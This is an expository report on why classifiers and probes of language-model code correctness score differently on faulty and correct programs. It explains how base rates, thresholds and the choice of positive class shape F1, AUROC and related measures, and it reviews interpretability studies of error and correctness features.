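# Why faulty outputs can be easier to detect than correct ones are to confirm

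## How classifiers of correct and faulty programs are scored

A correctness classifier decides whether a computer program, often one written by a language model, does what it should. Its scores on faulty and correct programs can be very different, even though it makes the same yes-or-no decision about both. In *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, whether programs written for supercomputers contained errors. Claude flagged 97.7% of the faulty programs but accepted only 45.2% of the correct ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked inside Google's small model Gemma-2 and reported scores on F1, a common measure, of 0.821 for predicting faulty code and 0.504 for predicting correct code. Such a gap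 may come from the language models, the programs, or only the way the scores are calculated, and finding out which requires knowing what each score measures.

### Programs, labels and classifiers

A program's specification states what the program must do, in words, tests or formal logic. The program is correct if it meets the specification on every input that the specification allows, and faulty if it fails on at least one. Most programs can't be run on every input, so experimenters usually substitute a set of tests. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, follow the common practice of counting a program as correct if it passes all the tests. This makes the "faulty" label more trustworthy than the "correct" label, because a program that fails a sound test is certainly faulty, while one that passes every test may still fail on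 an untested input.

Other experiments use programs whose faults are already known. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) pairs a correct solution with a faulty one for each of more than 700 programming tasks, so half of its programs are faulty by design. Auville and colleagues gave Claude a benchmark of about 2,000 short programs, each either correct or wrong in a documented way. The programs use MPI, the standard for exchanging data between the parts of a supercomputer program.

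Some classifiers never look at the finished text of a verdict and read the model's internal state instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Campos and colleagues gave a model a problem and a candidate program, asked whether the program was correct, and recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the question. They then fitted a logistic regression, which computes

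$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the program is correct. The fitting procedure chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from 512 passing and 512 failing programs. The recipe comes from outside programming: as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) recounts, earlier researchers had found that a linear boundary in the hidden states separates true statements from false ones. A probe can also read more than one position. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes that take a single token's hidden state and others that take the states of all the code tokens in sequence.

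A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary that Tahimic and Cheng used has eight times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so any one feature stays inactive on most inputs. Training uses no correctness labels. Afterwards, a researcher uses labelled programs to find a feature that is more strongly active on faulty programs than on correct ones, or the reverse, and takes the strength of that feature as a score. A probe instead computes its score from the whole hidden state, using weights fitted to the task.

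A judge is a language model that reads the program as text and gives a verdict. Jin and Chen's simplest prompt contains the requirement, the code and the question "Does the code meet the requirement?", and allows only Yes or No as an answer. With their longer prompts, the judge must also give an explanation, and with the longest, a repaired program as well. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies generative verifiers, which are judges that write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions.

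If a classifier gives a score rather than a bare Yes or No, someone has to choose the threshold above which a program counts as faulty, and can adjust it afterwards. Campos and colleagues get a score from a judge too, by recording the probability that the model assigns to the answer Yes.

### One table, scored twice

In a hypothetical test of 100 programs, 75 are faulty and 25 are correct, so the base rate of faulty programs (their share of all programs tested) is 75%. A classifier gives each program a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. There are four possible outcomes, since a program is either faulty or correct and either flagged or not.

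| | Flagged as faulty | Accepted as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 60 (caught faults) | 15 (false acceptances) | 75 |
| Correct programs | 5 (false alarms) | 20 (correct acceptances) | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The fault detection rate is the share of faulty programs that the classifier flags, here 60 of 75, or 0.80. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts, here 20 of 25, also 0.80. By these two measures, it does equally well on both classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so it is 0.80 too. Plain accuracy, the share of all programs classified correctly, is also 0.80 here, but it gives more weight to the larger class.

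Precision, recall and F1 need one more decision, namely which class to call "positive". Recall is the share of the positive class that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of its positive calls that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the positive items found, $FP$ the negative items wrongly called positive and $FN$ the positive items missed. Here is the same table scored both ways.

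| | "Faulty" as positive | "Correct" as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60/75 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Precision | 60/65 = 0.92 | 20/35 = 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier and its decisions are the same whichever class is treated as positive, but F1 changes because five false alarms are few relative to 60 caught faults, while 15 false acceptances are many relative to 20 correct acceptances. F1 also leaves out one cell of the table, which is the 20 correct acceptances when "faulty" is the positive class. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme example with 1,000 items, 50 of them in the smaller class. F1 is 0.727 with the smaller class as positive and 0.984 with the larger.

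AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty program gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the only suspicion scores are 1 for a flag and 0 for an acceptance. The table contains 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of a faulty and a correct program. The faulty program has the higher score in 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs and the lower score in 15 × 5 = 75, and the remaining 600 are ties. AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 300) / 1,875 = 0.80. With only two score values, AUROC always equals balanced accuracy, but with finer scores the two usually differ. Making "correct" the positive class and reversing the scores also gives 0.80, because each pair is still ranked the same way.

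AUROC depends on which pairs of programs are compared. Campos and colleagues report both a pooled AUROC, which compares programs written for different problems, and a within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs written for the same problem.

The point about turning scores round holds for any score whatever. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put it in one line. If $S$ is the score of a random success and $E$ that of a random error, then

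$$P(S>E) = P(-E>-S)$$

Multiplying a suspicion score by −1 turns it into a confidence score. Every pair of a correct and a faulty program that was ranked correctly still is, so a fault detector is also a correctness detector with exactly the same AUROC. The conversion requires no additional training or data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments show how differently the same ranking can score under another measure. They tested whether an image classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, AUROC was 93% both for picking out the right answers and for picking out the wrong ones. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 100% after rounding for the right answers and 43% for the wrong ones. But the classifier was right about 95% of the time, so random guessing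 would have scored about 95% and 5%, which makes the 43% the bigger improvement on chance.

### Where a gap can come from

If one score ranks correct and faulty programs equally well by construction, any gap between detecting faulty programs and confirming correct ones must come from the threshold, the base rate, the shape of the score distributions, or the use of two different scores.

Moving a classifier's threshold raises its accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other. Baygin and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same set of simulated scores. At one threshold, the classifier correctly identified 78% of the positive class and 96% of the negative class. At another, it identified 95% and 81%, so the positive class then had the higher rate.

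A judge's prompt can have a similar effect. After the lopsided result with Claude, Auville and colleagues used a more sceptical prompt, in which they told the model to assume the code was correct unless it found irrefutable evidence otherwise. The fault detection rate fell from 97.7% to 75.1%, and the correct acceptance rate rose from 45.2% to 95.2%. This was probably more than a shift of threshold, since balanced accuracy also rose, from about 0.71 to 0.85. Still, Claude was better at finding faults than at confirming correctness only with the first prompt.

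The same experiment shows how the base rate affects F1. Accuracy is the average of the two rates weighted by class size, so one can calculate from the published accuracies that about 81% of the test programs were faulty. With "faulty" as the positive class, F1 was 0.927 under the original prompt and 0.853 under the sceptical one. With "correct" as the positive class, it would have been roughly 0.58 and 0.64. Under the sceptical prompt, Claude had a higher rate on correct programs than on faulty ones, yet F1 was still much higher for the faulty class.

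Base rates also vary widely between experiments, and whether most programs are correct or faulty depends on which model wrote them and for what task. In Campos and colleagues' data, 24% of the C++ programs that the model Qwen3-Coder wrote passed their tests, compared with 80% of the programs that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote for the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

The shape of the score distributions, however, can create a real asymmetry. Suppose half of the faulty programs contain a glaring defect and score above every correct program, while the other half get scores just like those of correct programs. AUROC is 0.75 whichever class is treated as positive. Someone who tolerates false alarms on 10% of the correct programs can catch 55% of the faulty ones. But someone who tolerates false acceptance of 10% of the faulty programs can accept only 20% of the correct ones, because half of the faulty programs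 are indistinguishable from correct ones by score. A single AUROC figure doesn't show this difference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a more general example of two classifiers with equal AUROC. With false alarms held below 10%, one detects up to 80% of the positive class and the other only 50%. The textbook recommends looking at the whole receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection against false alarms.

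Finally, a researcher may be comparing two different scores without realizing it. Tahimic and Cheng chose one sparse autoencoder feature to predict faulty code and another to predict correct code. Reversing a score's sign gives the same AUROC for the opposite label, but two different features can have different AUROCs. The better feature, with its sign reversed, can also predict the other label, so that reversed score should be the baseline before anyone concludes that correctness is harder to rank than faultiness.

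### Which class is "positive"

Authors disagree on which class to call positive, so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. Auville and colleagues treat "faulty" as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct program that the classifier flags. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) does the same. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positive is a faulty program that the judge accepts. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), which tests whether language models can write formal conditions that a program's output must satisfy, also uses "false positive" to mean accepting a wrong output, and notes that many regard this as the more dangerous error. Zhou and colleagues' true positive rate is likewise the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and their true negative rate is the share of wrong answers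 that it rejects.

A "false positive rate of 5%" can mean that a tool wrongly flags one correct program in 20, or that it accepts one faulty program in 20. From here on, this report gives all such figures as fault detection rates and correct acceptance rates, or as false alarms and false acceptances, regardless of the original terms. For instance, Jin and Chen report a false positive rate of 2.4% and a false negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o on the HumanEval benchmark, which correspond to a fault detection rate of 97.6% and a correct acceptance rate of 73.8%.

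## The view that models represent errors but not correctness

One explanation for the gap is that a language model's activations carry a signal that something is wrong with a program but no comparable signal that a program is right. On this view, a classifier that reads the activations can detect the error signal in faulty programs, but its only evidence that a program is correct is the absence of that signal.

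Training could plausibly produce a model that represents errors but not correctness. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and error messages, bug reports and corrections tend to follow faulty code, while working code is usually followed by more code. A signal meaning roughly "an error is coming" would therefore improve a model's predictions. The model could treat working code as the default and have no separate signal for it.

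### Searching Gemma-2 for features

The most direct evidence comes from Tahimic and Cheng, who looked for signals of both correctness and error in Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. They gave it tasks from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of about 1,000 short programming problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and a line to start the answer. The model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

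They recorded the hidden state in each of the model's 26 layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and used ready-made sparse autoencoders to split it into features. They discarded every feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, to filter out common language patterns. They used half of the problems to select features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for the tests.

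To find features that predict correctness, they gave each feature a t-statistic:

$$t^{\text{correct}} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_f}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_c^2}{N_c}+\dfrac{\sigma_f^2}{N_f}}}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength on problems where the model went on to write a correct program, $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the same for faulty programs, and $N_c$ and $N_f$ count the programs in each class. The means and standard deviations exclude problems on which the feature was inactive. The statistic is the difference in average strength between the two classes, divided by the uncertainty of that difference. Swapping the classes flips only the sign and gives the statistic for features that are stronger before faulty programs.

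Tahimic and Cheng also wanted features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state and watching how the output changes. For this they preferred features that work like a switch, so they used a separation score:

$$s^{\text{correct}} = f_c - f_f$$

where $f_c$ is the share of correct programs for which the feature was active at all, and $f_f$ is the same share for faulty programs. Again, swapping the classes gives the score for faulty programs.

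They kept the top feature on each measure, four in all. The best predictor of faulty programs had a t-statistic of 5.68, and the best predictor of correct ones had 5.09. The steering features had separation scores of 0.221 for correct programs and 0.201 for faulty ones, so even the better one was active only 22 percentage points more often in one class than in the other. The largest of many thousands of t-statistics will be high even if no feature carries any information, so the scores on fresh problems are a better guide to whether a feature is informative.

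| | Predictor of faulty programs | Predictor of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Recall for its own class | 0.985 | 0.828 |
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.362 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |

Tahimic and Cheng then checked which next tokens each feature makes more likely. The error feature mostly promoted words meaning "nothing": "none", "None", "NONE" and the Japanese "なし". A Python function that returns no value gives back None, so a link with broken programs makes sense. A few promoted tokens, such as "SourceChecksum" and a Polish word for "authoritative", had no obvious connection. The correctness feature promoted fragments like "edea" and "4141", strings of Arabic letters and the marker that ends a text. They interpret the error feature as a response to anomalies and the correctness feature as a response to formatting, which would make the correctness feature respond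 to tidy but faulty code too. They conclude that models develop "anomaly detectors rather than validity assessors".

Two further results fit this reading. Making the model's choice of tokens more random raised the error feature's F1 from 0.821 to as much as 0.986, while the correctness feature got worse. The error feature also still worked, with an F1 of 0.772, in the version of Gemma-2 that Google had trained further to follow instructions, although the feature's sparse autoencoder was not trained on that version's activations.

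The two predictors, however, have about the same AUROC, and both rank correct programs above faulty ones only a little better than chance. They differ only in F1, and a base rate of 70% faulty programs can produce most of such a gap by itself. The promoted tokens are also largely inconclusive. Those promoted by the correctness feature don't look much like formatting, and the feature couldn't have been responding to a program's formatting, because no program had been written yet.

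### An error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

A much more convincing error signal comes from a larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Among about a million features, they found one that responds to faulty code.

They began with a Python function that takes two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells the second as `rihgt` when adding them. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It did the same for similar bugs in C and in Scheme, a very different programming language, but stayed inactive when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it isn't a general detector of typing errors. It was also active on other kinds of errors in code, including division by zero, a request to repeat a message −1 times, text added to a number, writes to invalid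 memory and the assertion that 1 equals 2.

Templeton and colleagues then changed the feature's strength and let Claude continue the text. With a correct version of the addition function, they set the feature to three times its normal maximum. Claude should have predicted the answer, 3, but instead predicted a detailed error message about Python being unable to add two whole numbers. With the misspelled version, they set the feature to a large negative value, and Claude predicted the result the function would have given without the bug. When they also added a prompt symbol to mark the start of a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though this depended on the exact wording of the input.

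This strongly supports half of the view, that models represent errors. The suppression result also gives some support to the idea that working code is the default, because pushing the error signal down was enough to make Claude continue as if the code worked. But a feature of this kind never takes negative values on its own, so the experiment put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

This experiment provides little evidence for the other half of the view, that models don't represent correctness. Templeton and colleagues studied one feature, and didn't measure how many faults it detects or compare it with a feature for correct code. They suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. Most of their examples are faults that would crash a program or stop it with an error message, so the feature might represent something narrower, such as an expectation of an error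 message. Most programs that fail a benchmark like MBPP probably run without an error message but return the wrong answer.

The same dictionary contains a feature for functions that perform addition. It was active on a function that added only by calling another function, and inactive when the called function multiplied. Forcing the feature on while Claude multiplied 1 by 2 made Claude answer 3 and explain that the function returns a sum. So Claude represents at least some of what a program does. Correctness is a relation between what a program does and what someone asked for, and a model could compare the two when needed without a single feature that means "correct".

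### True, false and neither

Researchers can test the same idea outside programming with statements of fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, where a signal for one would automatically be a signal for the other. Their reason is that a model may also have no information for or against a statement.

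They assembled more than 22,000 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true ("The city of Mâcon is located in France"), some were false, and some were neither, because they were about things that don't exist ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"). A program generated the made-up names from typical letter sequences, and the researchers used databases, dictionaries and web searches to remove any that turned out to be real. About half of the statements contained a "not", so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a matching city and country.

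Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three linear probes on each of 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One probe separated true statements from all others, another did the same for false statements, and the third for statements that were neither. Each probe yields a direction in the model's activations. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the "true" and "false" directions would be exact opposites, and their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they contain, would be 1. With the best-performing method, it was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

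The result doesn't show that either truth or falsehood is better represented, though "not symmetrically" can easily suggest it. If the activations for true, false and neither formed three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, no class would have an advantage, but the directions from the centre to the "true" and "false" corners would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180. By the usual definition, two directions of equal length at that angle have an effective rank of 1.93. This matches the measured value, which is therefore what one would expect if models represented all three classes equally well.

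The combined probe also seems to detect true and false statements at similar rates. Averaged over the 16 models and three datasets, it recognised about 81% of the true statements and 82% of the false ones. For most of the rest, it either abstained or confused true with false. If models represented only errors, the two rates should differ much more.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also checked whether models use the "true" direction. They stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the hidden state along the direction or against it. They then measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", by a different amount than the probability of a random ending of the same length. At the stronger of two settings, the amounts differed in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. This means that for simple facts, models have a signal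 for truth that affects what they write.

The third category does carry over to programs. When a classifier detects no fault, the program may be correct, or the model may be unable to assess it. The absence of an error signal would then be weak evidence of correctness, even if the model represents correctness well for the programs it can assess. This claim is more modest than Tahimic and Cheng's, and nobody has yet tested it on code with a three-way design like this one.

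### Changing the features in Gemma-2

A feature can predict an outcome without influencing it, so Tahimic and Cheng also intervened in the model. These experiments reversed the pattern in their F1 scores, because they revealed a correctness feature with a large influence but no faultiness feature that worked.

For the most striking result, they removed a direction from the model entirely. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state:

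$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is the direction to be removed. After this change, the model can no longer write anything along $d$. When they removed the steering feature for correct programs, 83.6% of the problems that the model had solved came out wrong. Removing a control feature, one that didn't distinguish the two classes at all, broke 19.0%. They had hoped that removing the steering feature for faulty programs would repair some of them, but it repaired only 2.2%, compared with 5.5% for the control.

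The direction may have little to do with correctness, so this result may only appear to contradict the claim that the model has no representation of correctness. After the removal, the model mostly wrote comments or nothing instead of a program. The comments were relevant to the task, so the model still had some information about what to do. Any direction that a model needs to write code is also needed to write correct code. This feature promotes tokens for spaces, tabs and comment signs, which is consistent with a role in starting code. A better test would be to find a direction whose removal leaves the model writing complete programs that run but give wrong answers.

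Adding the direction gave weaker results. It turned 4.04% of the faulty programs into correct ones and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Together with the pass rate, these percentages fit a test set of 272 faulty and 116 correct programs, so it repaired 11 programs and broke 17. Some of the repairs were real improvements, such as a function that was supposed to count the letters in a text but gave every letter a count of zero until steering made it count them. Still, removing the irrelevant control feature had repaired about 15 programs, so almost any disturbance may produce a handful of repairs.

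Tahimic and Cheng also measured the model's attention, that is, how much each part of the prompt contributed to the computation at its last token. Adding the correctness direction raised the share going to the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, while adding the direction for faulty programs lowered it by 12.7 points. This suggests that the correctness direction may also make the model rely more on the test cases in the prompt. That would help it write correct programs without representing whether any particular program is correct.

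Steering the model towards faulty programs failed. The search for a suitable strength ended at 287, about ten times the value for the correctness direction, where the model just repeated the digit 8. Steering with the control feature at the same strength also ruined the output.

Tahimic and Cheng reasonably blame this failure on their search, writing that separation scores are a poor way to find features for faulty code. But they attribute the poor F1 of their correctness predictor to the model itself, concluding that it lacks a representation of correctness. A poor search could also explain that result, so it doesn't show that the representation is missing.

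Their search was also likely to miss a correctness signal if there was one. A sparse autoencoder's training penalises active features, so it is unlikely to learn a separate feature for something present in all ordinary working code. The filter for general text could also have removed such a feature, because the text sample came from a collection that includes a lot of code. Errors are much easier to find with these tools because they are rare and distinctive.

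### One direction with two ends

Researchers who don't use sparse autoencoders usually look for a single direction that separates correct from faulty programs. *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) compares the hidden states for correct and incorrect programs written for the same task, and finds a representation of correctness in each of four models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) instead maps how a model's internal features influence one another while the model writes a program, and predicts correctness from the shape of the resulting network. In Python, C++ and Java, this worked better than predicting correctness from surface characteristics. It also allowed targeted changes inside the model that fixed faulty logic.

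Such results show that activations contain information about correctness, but they can't show whether the model represents correctness, errors or both. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average hidden state for faulty programs from the average for correct ones. The result points from "faulty" to "correct" because of how it is calculated, so one could call it a correctness direction even if the model had only an error signal.

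Steering is more informative, because adding a direction and subtracting it are separate experiments that can have different results. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, reports both experiments on the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. The measure was pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with its first program, on MBPP+, a version of the MBPP benchmark with more tests. Adding the direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

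These effects are far better than the net loss of about six programs in Gemma-2, and they are roughly the same size in both directions. Models with only an error signal could still produce this pattern, since suppressing errors could raise the pass rate, as it led Claude to correct a misspelling. But the pattern gives no reason to say that correctness is what the models fail to represent. A single direction that runs from incorrect to correct, and can be used both ways, fits the results at least as well as an error detector alone. As with Gemma-2, the direction may also control something broader that affects the pass rate, such as how closely the model follows the task.

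The paper adds that a direction that separates the two classes well may not steer well. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies correctness signals in models that write code by gradually filling in masked text, also distinguishes reading a signal from using it to change behaviour. It cites earlier work in which directions could detect signs of made-up statements but failed to correct them. Gemma-2 can therefore have both a usable predictor of faulty programs and a powerful steering direction for correct ones. They are different features, and the experiments measured different things.

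Models also may not represent correctness as a single thing. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* reports that no single method of extracting a direction works best in every setting. It also tests directions fitted to pairs in which the faulty program is a slightly altered copy of the correct one, so the two differ in little besides the fault. Directions fitted to some of these pairs could separate other pairs of the same kind, so the alterations left a consistent trace. But on ordinary benchmark programs, these directions did worse than directions fitted to a model's own plausible failed attempts. The signal that distinguishes a program from a deliberately damaged copy seems to be only part of what distinguishes programs a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

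## The view that base rates and thresholds produce the gap

Tahimic and Cheng based their claim that Gemma-2 detects errors but not correctness on the F1 scores of two features, 0.821 for the one that predicts faulty programs and 0.504 for the one that predicts correct programs. But 70% of the programs were faulty, and at that base rate, rules that ignore the program get a similar pair of scores. If the base rate and the choice of threshold alone can produce the gap, the gap isn't evidence about what the model represents.

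### The F1 of a rule that flags everything

Suppose that a share $p$ of $n$ programs is faulty and a rule flags all of them. It catches all $pn$ faulty programs, raises $(1-p)n$ false alarms and misses nothing, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2pn}{2pn+(1-p)n} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This gives 0.18 if 10% of the programs are faulty, 0.67 if half are, and 0.95 if 90% are. The same formula applies to a rule that accepts everything, with "correct" as the positive class and $p$ as the share of correct programs.

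No rule that ignores the programs has a higher expected F1 than flagging all of them. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) shows that flagging a random share $\theta$ of the items gives an expected F1 of $2p\theta/(p+\theta)$, which is highest when $\theta$ is 1. The paper recommends comparing every classifier with the best blind rule for the chosen measure, and treats failure to beat that rule as a major warning sign. In its example of predicting heart disease, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier both failed to beat the best blind rule on F1.

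Gemma-2 passed 29.9% of its problems, so the comparison looks like this.

| | "Faulty" as positive | "Correct" as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.701 | 0.299 |
| F1 of always giving that answer | 0.824 | 0.460 |
| F1 of the sparse autoencoder feature | 0.821 | 0.504 |

The error feature did slightly worse than always answering "faulty", and the correctness feature did slightly better than always answering "correct". The gap between these two fixed answers is 0.364, larger than the 0.317 gap between the two features.

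### Recovering the counts

Tahimic and Cheng don't publish the number of programs behind each score, but it can be calculated. Given the 272 faulty and 116 correct programs inferred earlier from their steering results, only one set of whole-number counts matches each feature's published precision and recall, and that set also reproduces the published F1.

| | Error feature | Correctness feature |
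|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged | 268 of 272 | 103 of 272 |
| Correct programs flagged | 113 of 116 | 20 of 116 |
| Programs accepted | 7 | 265 |

These counts treat a program that the correctness feature doesn't accept as flagged.

The error feature flagged 381 of the 388 programs, including nearly all of the correct ones. Of the programs it flagged, 70.3% were faulty, compared with 70.1% of all programs, so a flag gave a developer almost no information about whether a program was faulty. Of the seven programs it accepted, four were faulty and three were correct. The F1 for these decisions is 0.821 when "faulty" is the positive class and 0.05 when "correct" is.

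The correctness feature did poorly, accepting 96 of the 116 correct programs but also 169 of the 272 faulty ones. It was still somewhat informative, since 84% of the 123 programs it didn't accept were faulty. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using their error feature to flag programs for developers to review. At the published thresholds, it would work better to flag the programs their correctness feature doesn't accept.

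Youden's J gives a simple comparison of the two features. It is the share of its own class that a feature rightly selects minus the share of the other class that it wrongly selects. J is 0 on average for any rule that ignores the program being judged, and 1 for a perfect classifier. For the error feature, J is 0.985 − 0.974, or about 0.01, which is less than one standard error from zero. For the correctness feature, it is 0.828 − 0.621, or about 0.21, which is about four standard errors from zero. So the correctness feature distinguished between correct and faulty programs, despite its much lower F1, and the error feature did not detectably do so.

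The error feature still carries some information, though most of it is lost at the chosen threshold. Its AUROC was about 0.6, which is possible only if J is at least 0.1 at some threshold. Because the two features have about the same AUROC, the reversal also isn't evidence that Gemma-2 represents correctness better than error.

### The tuned model and the random samples

Two further results seemed to confirm that the error feature is robust, and the base rate matters for both.

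In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2, the error feature's F1 was 0.772. This model passed 38.4% of the problems, so always answering "faulty" would have scored 0.762. The feature scored 0.010 above that baseline, whereas in the original model it scored 0.003 below the equivalent baseline. Most of the drop in F1 from 0.821 to 0.772 therefore reflects the smaller share of faulty programs. The 0.772 is hard to interpret without precision and recall. If the test set again had 388 programs, the feature could have reached that score by flagging every faulty program and all but eight of the 149 correct ones, which would give a J of about 0.05. It could also have reached it by flagging 80% of the faulty programs and 44% of the correct ones, which would be much more useful.

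The other result is that F1 rose to as much as 0.986 when Gemma-2 chose its tokens more randomly. A detector that always answered "faulty" would get the same score if about 97% of the programs failed. Tahimic and Cheng don't report the pass rate at high temperature (the setting that controls this randomness), but a small model that picks many unlikely tokens could well fail that often.

They attribute the rise to anomalies remaining detectable however random the sampling is. That can't be right if they measured the feature at the last token of the prompt, as their method describes. Temperature affects only the tokens generated after that point, so the feature has the same strength on a given problem at every temperature. The temperature changed which programs passed, which probably also explains the correctness feature's decline at high temperature. If 97% of the programs failed and the feature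 still accepted the same share of each class, its F1 would fall from 0.504 to below 0.1.

### Why tuning for F1 leads to flagging everything

If the score is weak, a search for the highest F1 would choose a threshold close to one that flags 98% of programs, even though such a threshold looks like a mistake. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) explain why in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

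The denominator of F1, $2TP+FP+FN$, equals the number of faulty programs plus the number of flagged programs. Suppose a program has probability $s$ of being faulty. Flagging it adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2s$ to the numerator. This raises F1 if $2s$ is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is

$$s^* = \frac{F_1^*}{2}$$

where $F_1^*$ is the highest F1 that any threshold can achieve. Since F1 is never above 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. If the score carries no information, every program has the same probability of being faulty, and Lipton and colleagues proved that flagging all of them maximises the expected F1 at any base rate.

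With a weak score, the outcome depends heavily on which class is positive. For Gemma-2, flagging every program as faulty gives an F1 of 0.824, so leaving a program unflagged improves F1 only if its probability of being faulty is below 41%. The average probability is 70%. To bring a program below 41%, its score must be at least 3.3 times as common among correct programs as among faulty ones, and a feature with an AUROC of 0.6 will seldom provide such strong evidence. With "correct" as the positive class, accepting every program gives an F1 of 0.460, so the threshold is 23%, and the average probability of being correct is 30%. A score that is 1.4 times as common among faulty programs as among correct ones is enough to reject a program. In general, the required ratio is $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the positive class's share of programs. Two equally weak features, both tuned for F1, could therefore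 end up with very different thresholds. The error feature would flag nearly everything, while the correctness feature would still reject a fair number of programs, as in the recovered counts.

It is uncertain whether this happened. Tahimic and Cheng used a tenth of their problems to set thresholds but don't state what they optimised. They adapted their method from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which looked for features that predict whether a model will answer factual questions correctly. That paper also calibrated a threshold on a tenth of its data and reported the resulting F1, so F1 is a plausible guess for what Tahimic and Cheng optimised.

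Lipton and colleagues trained a system to assign subject terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853, and set each term's threshold to maximise the average F1 across terms. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had no useful information about these terms, so assigning them freely was the best policy for F1.

### Measures that resist the base rate

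The most direct remedy is to test on equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, as some of the code-review experiments do. The two blind rules then have the same F1, 0.667. But balancing a test set usually means discarding labelled programs, and it isn't necessary if a paper reports the two rates. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, uses a calibrated F1, which replaces the test set's base rate with any other that the researcher chooses. With equal classes, this becomes the formula that *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives for a version of F1 that ignores class sizes:

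$$F_1^{\text{balanced}} = \frac{2\,TPR}{TPR+FPR+1}$$

where $TPR$ is the share of the positive class that the classifier finds and $FPR$ is the share of the negative class that it wrongly includes. For the Gemma-2 features, this gives 0.666 for the error feature and 0.676 for the correctness feature, so the gap disappears.

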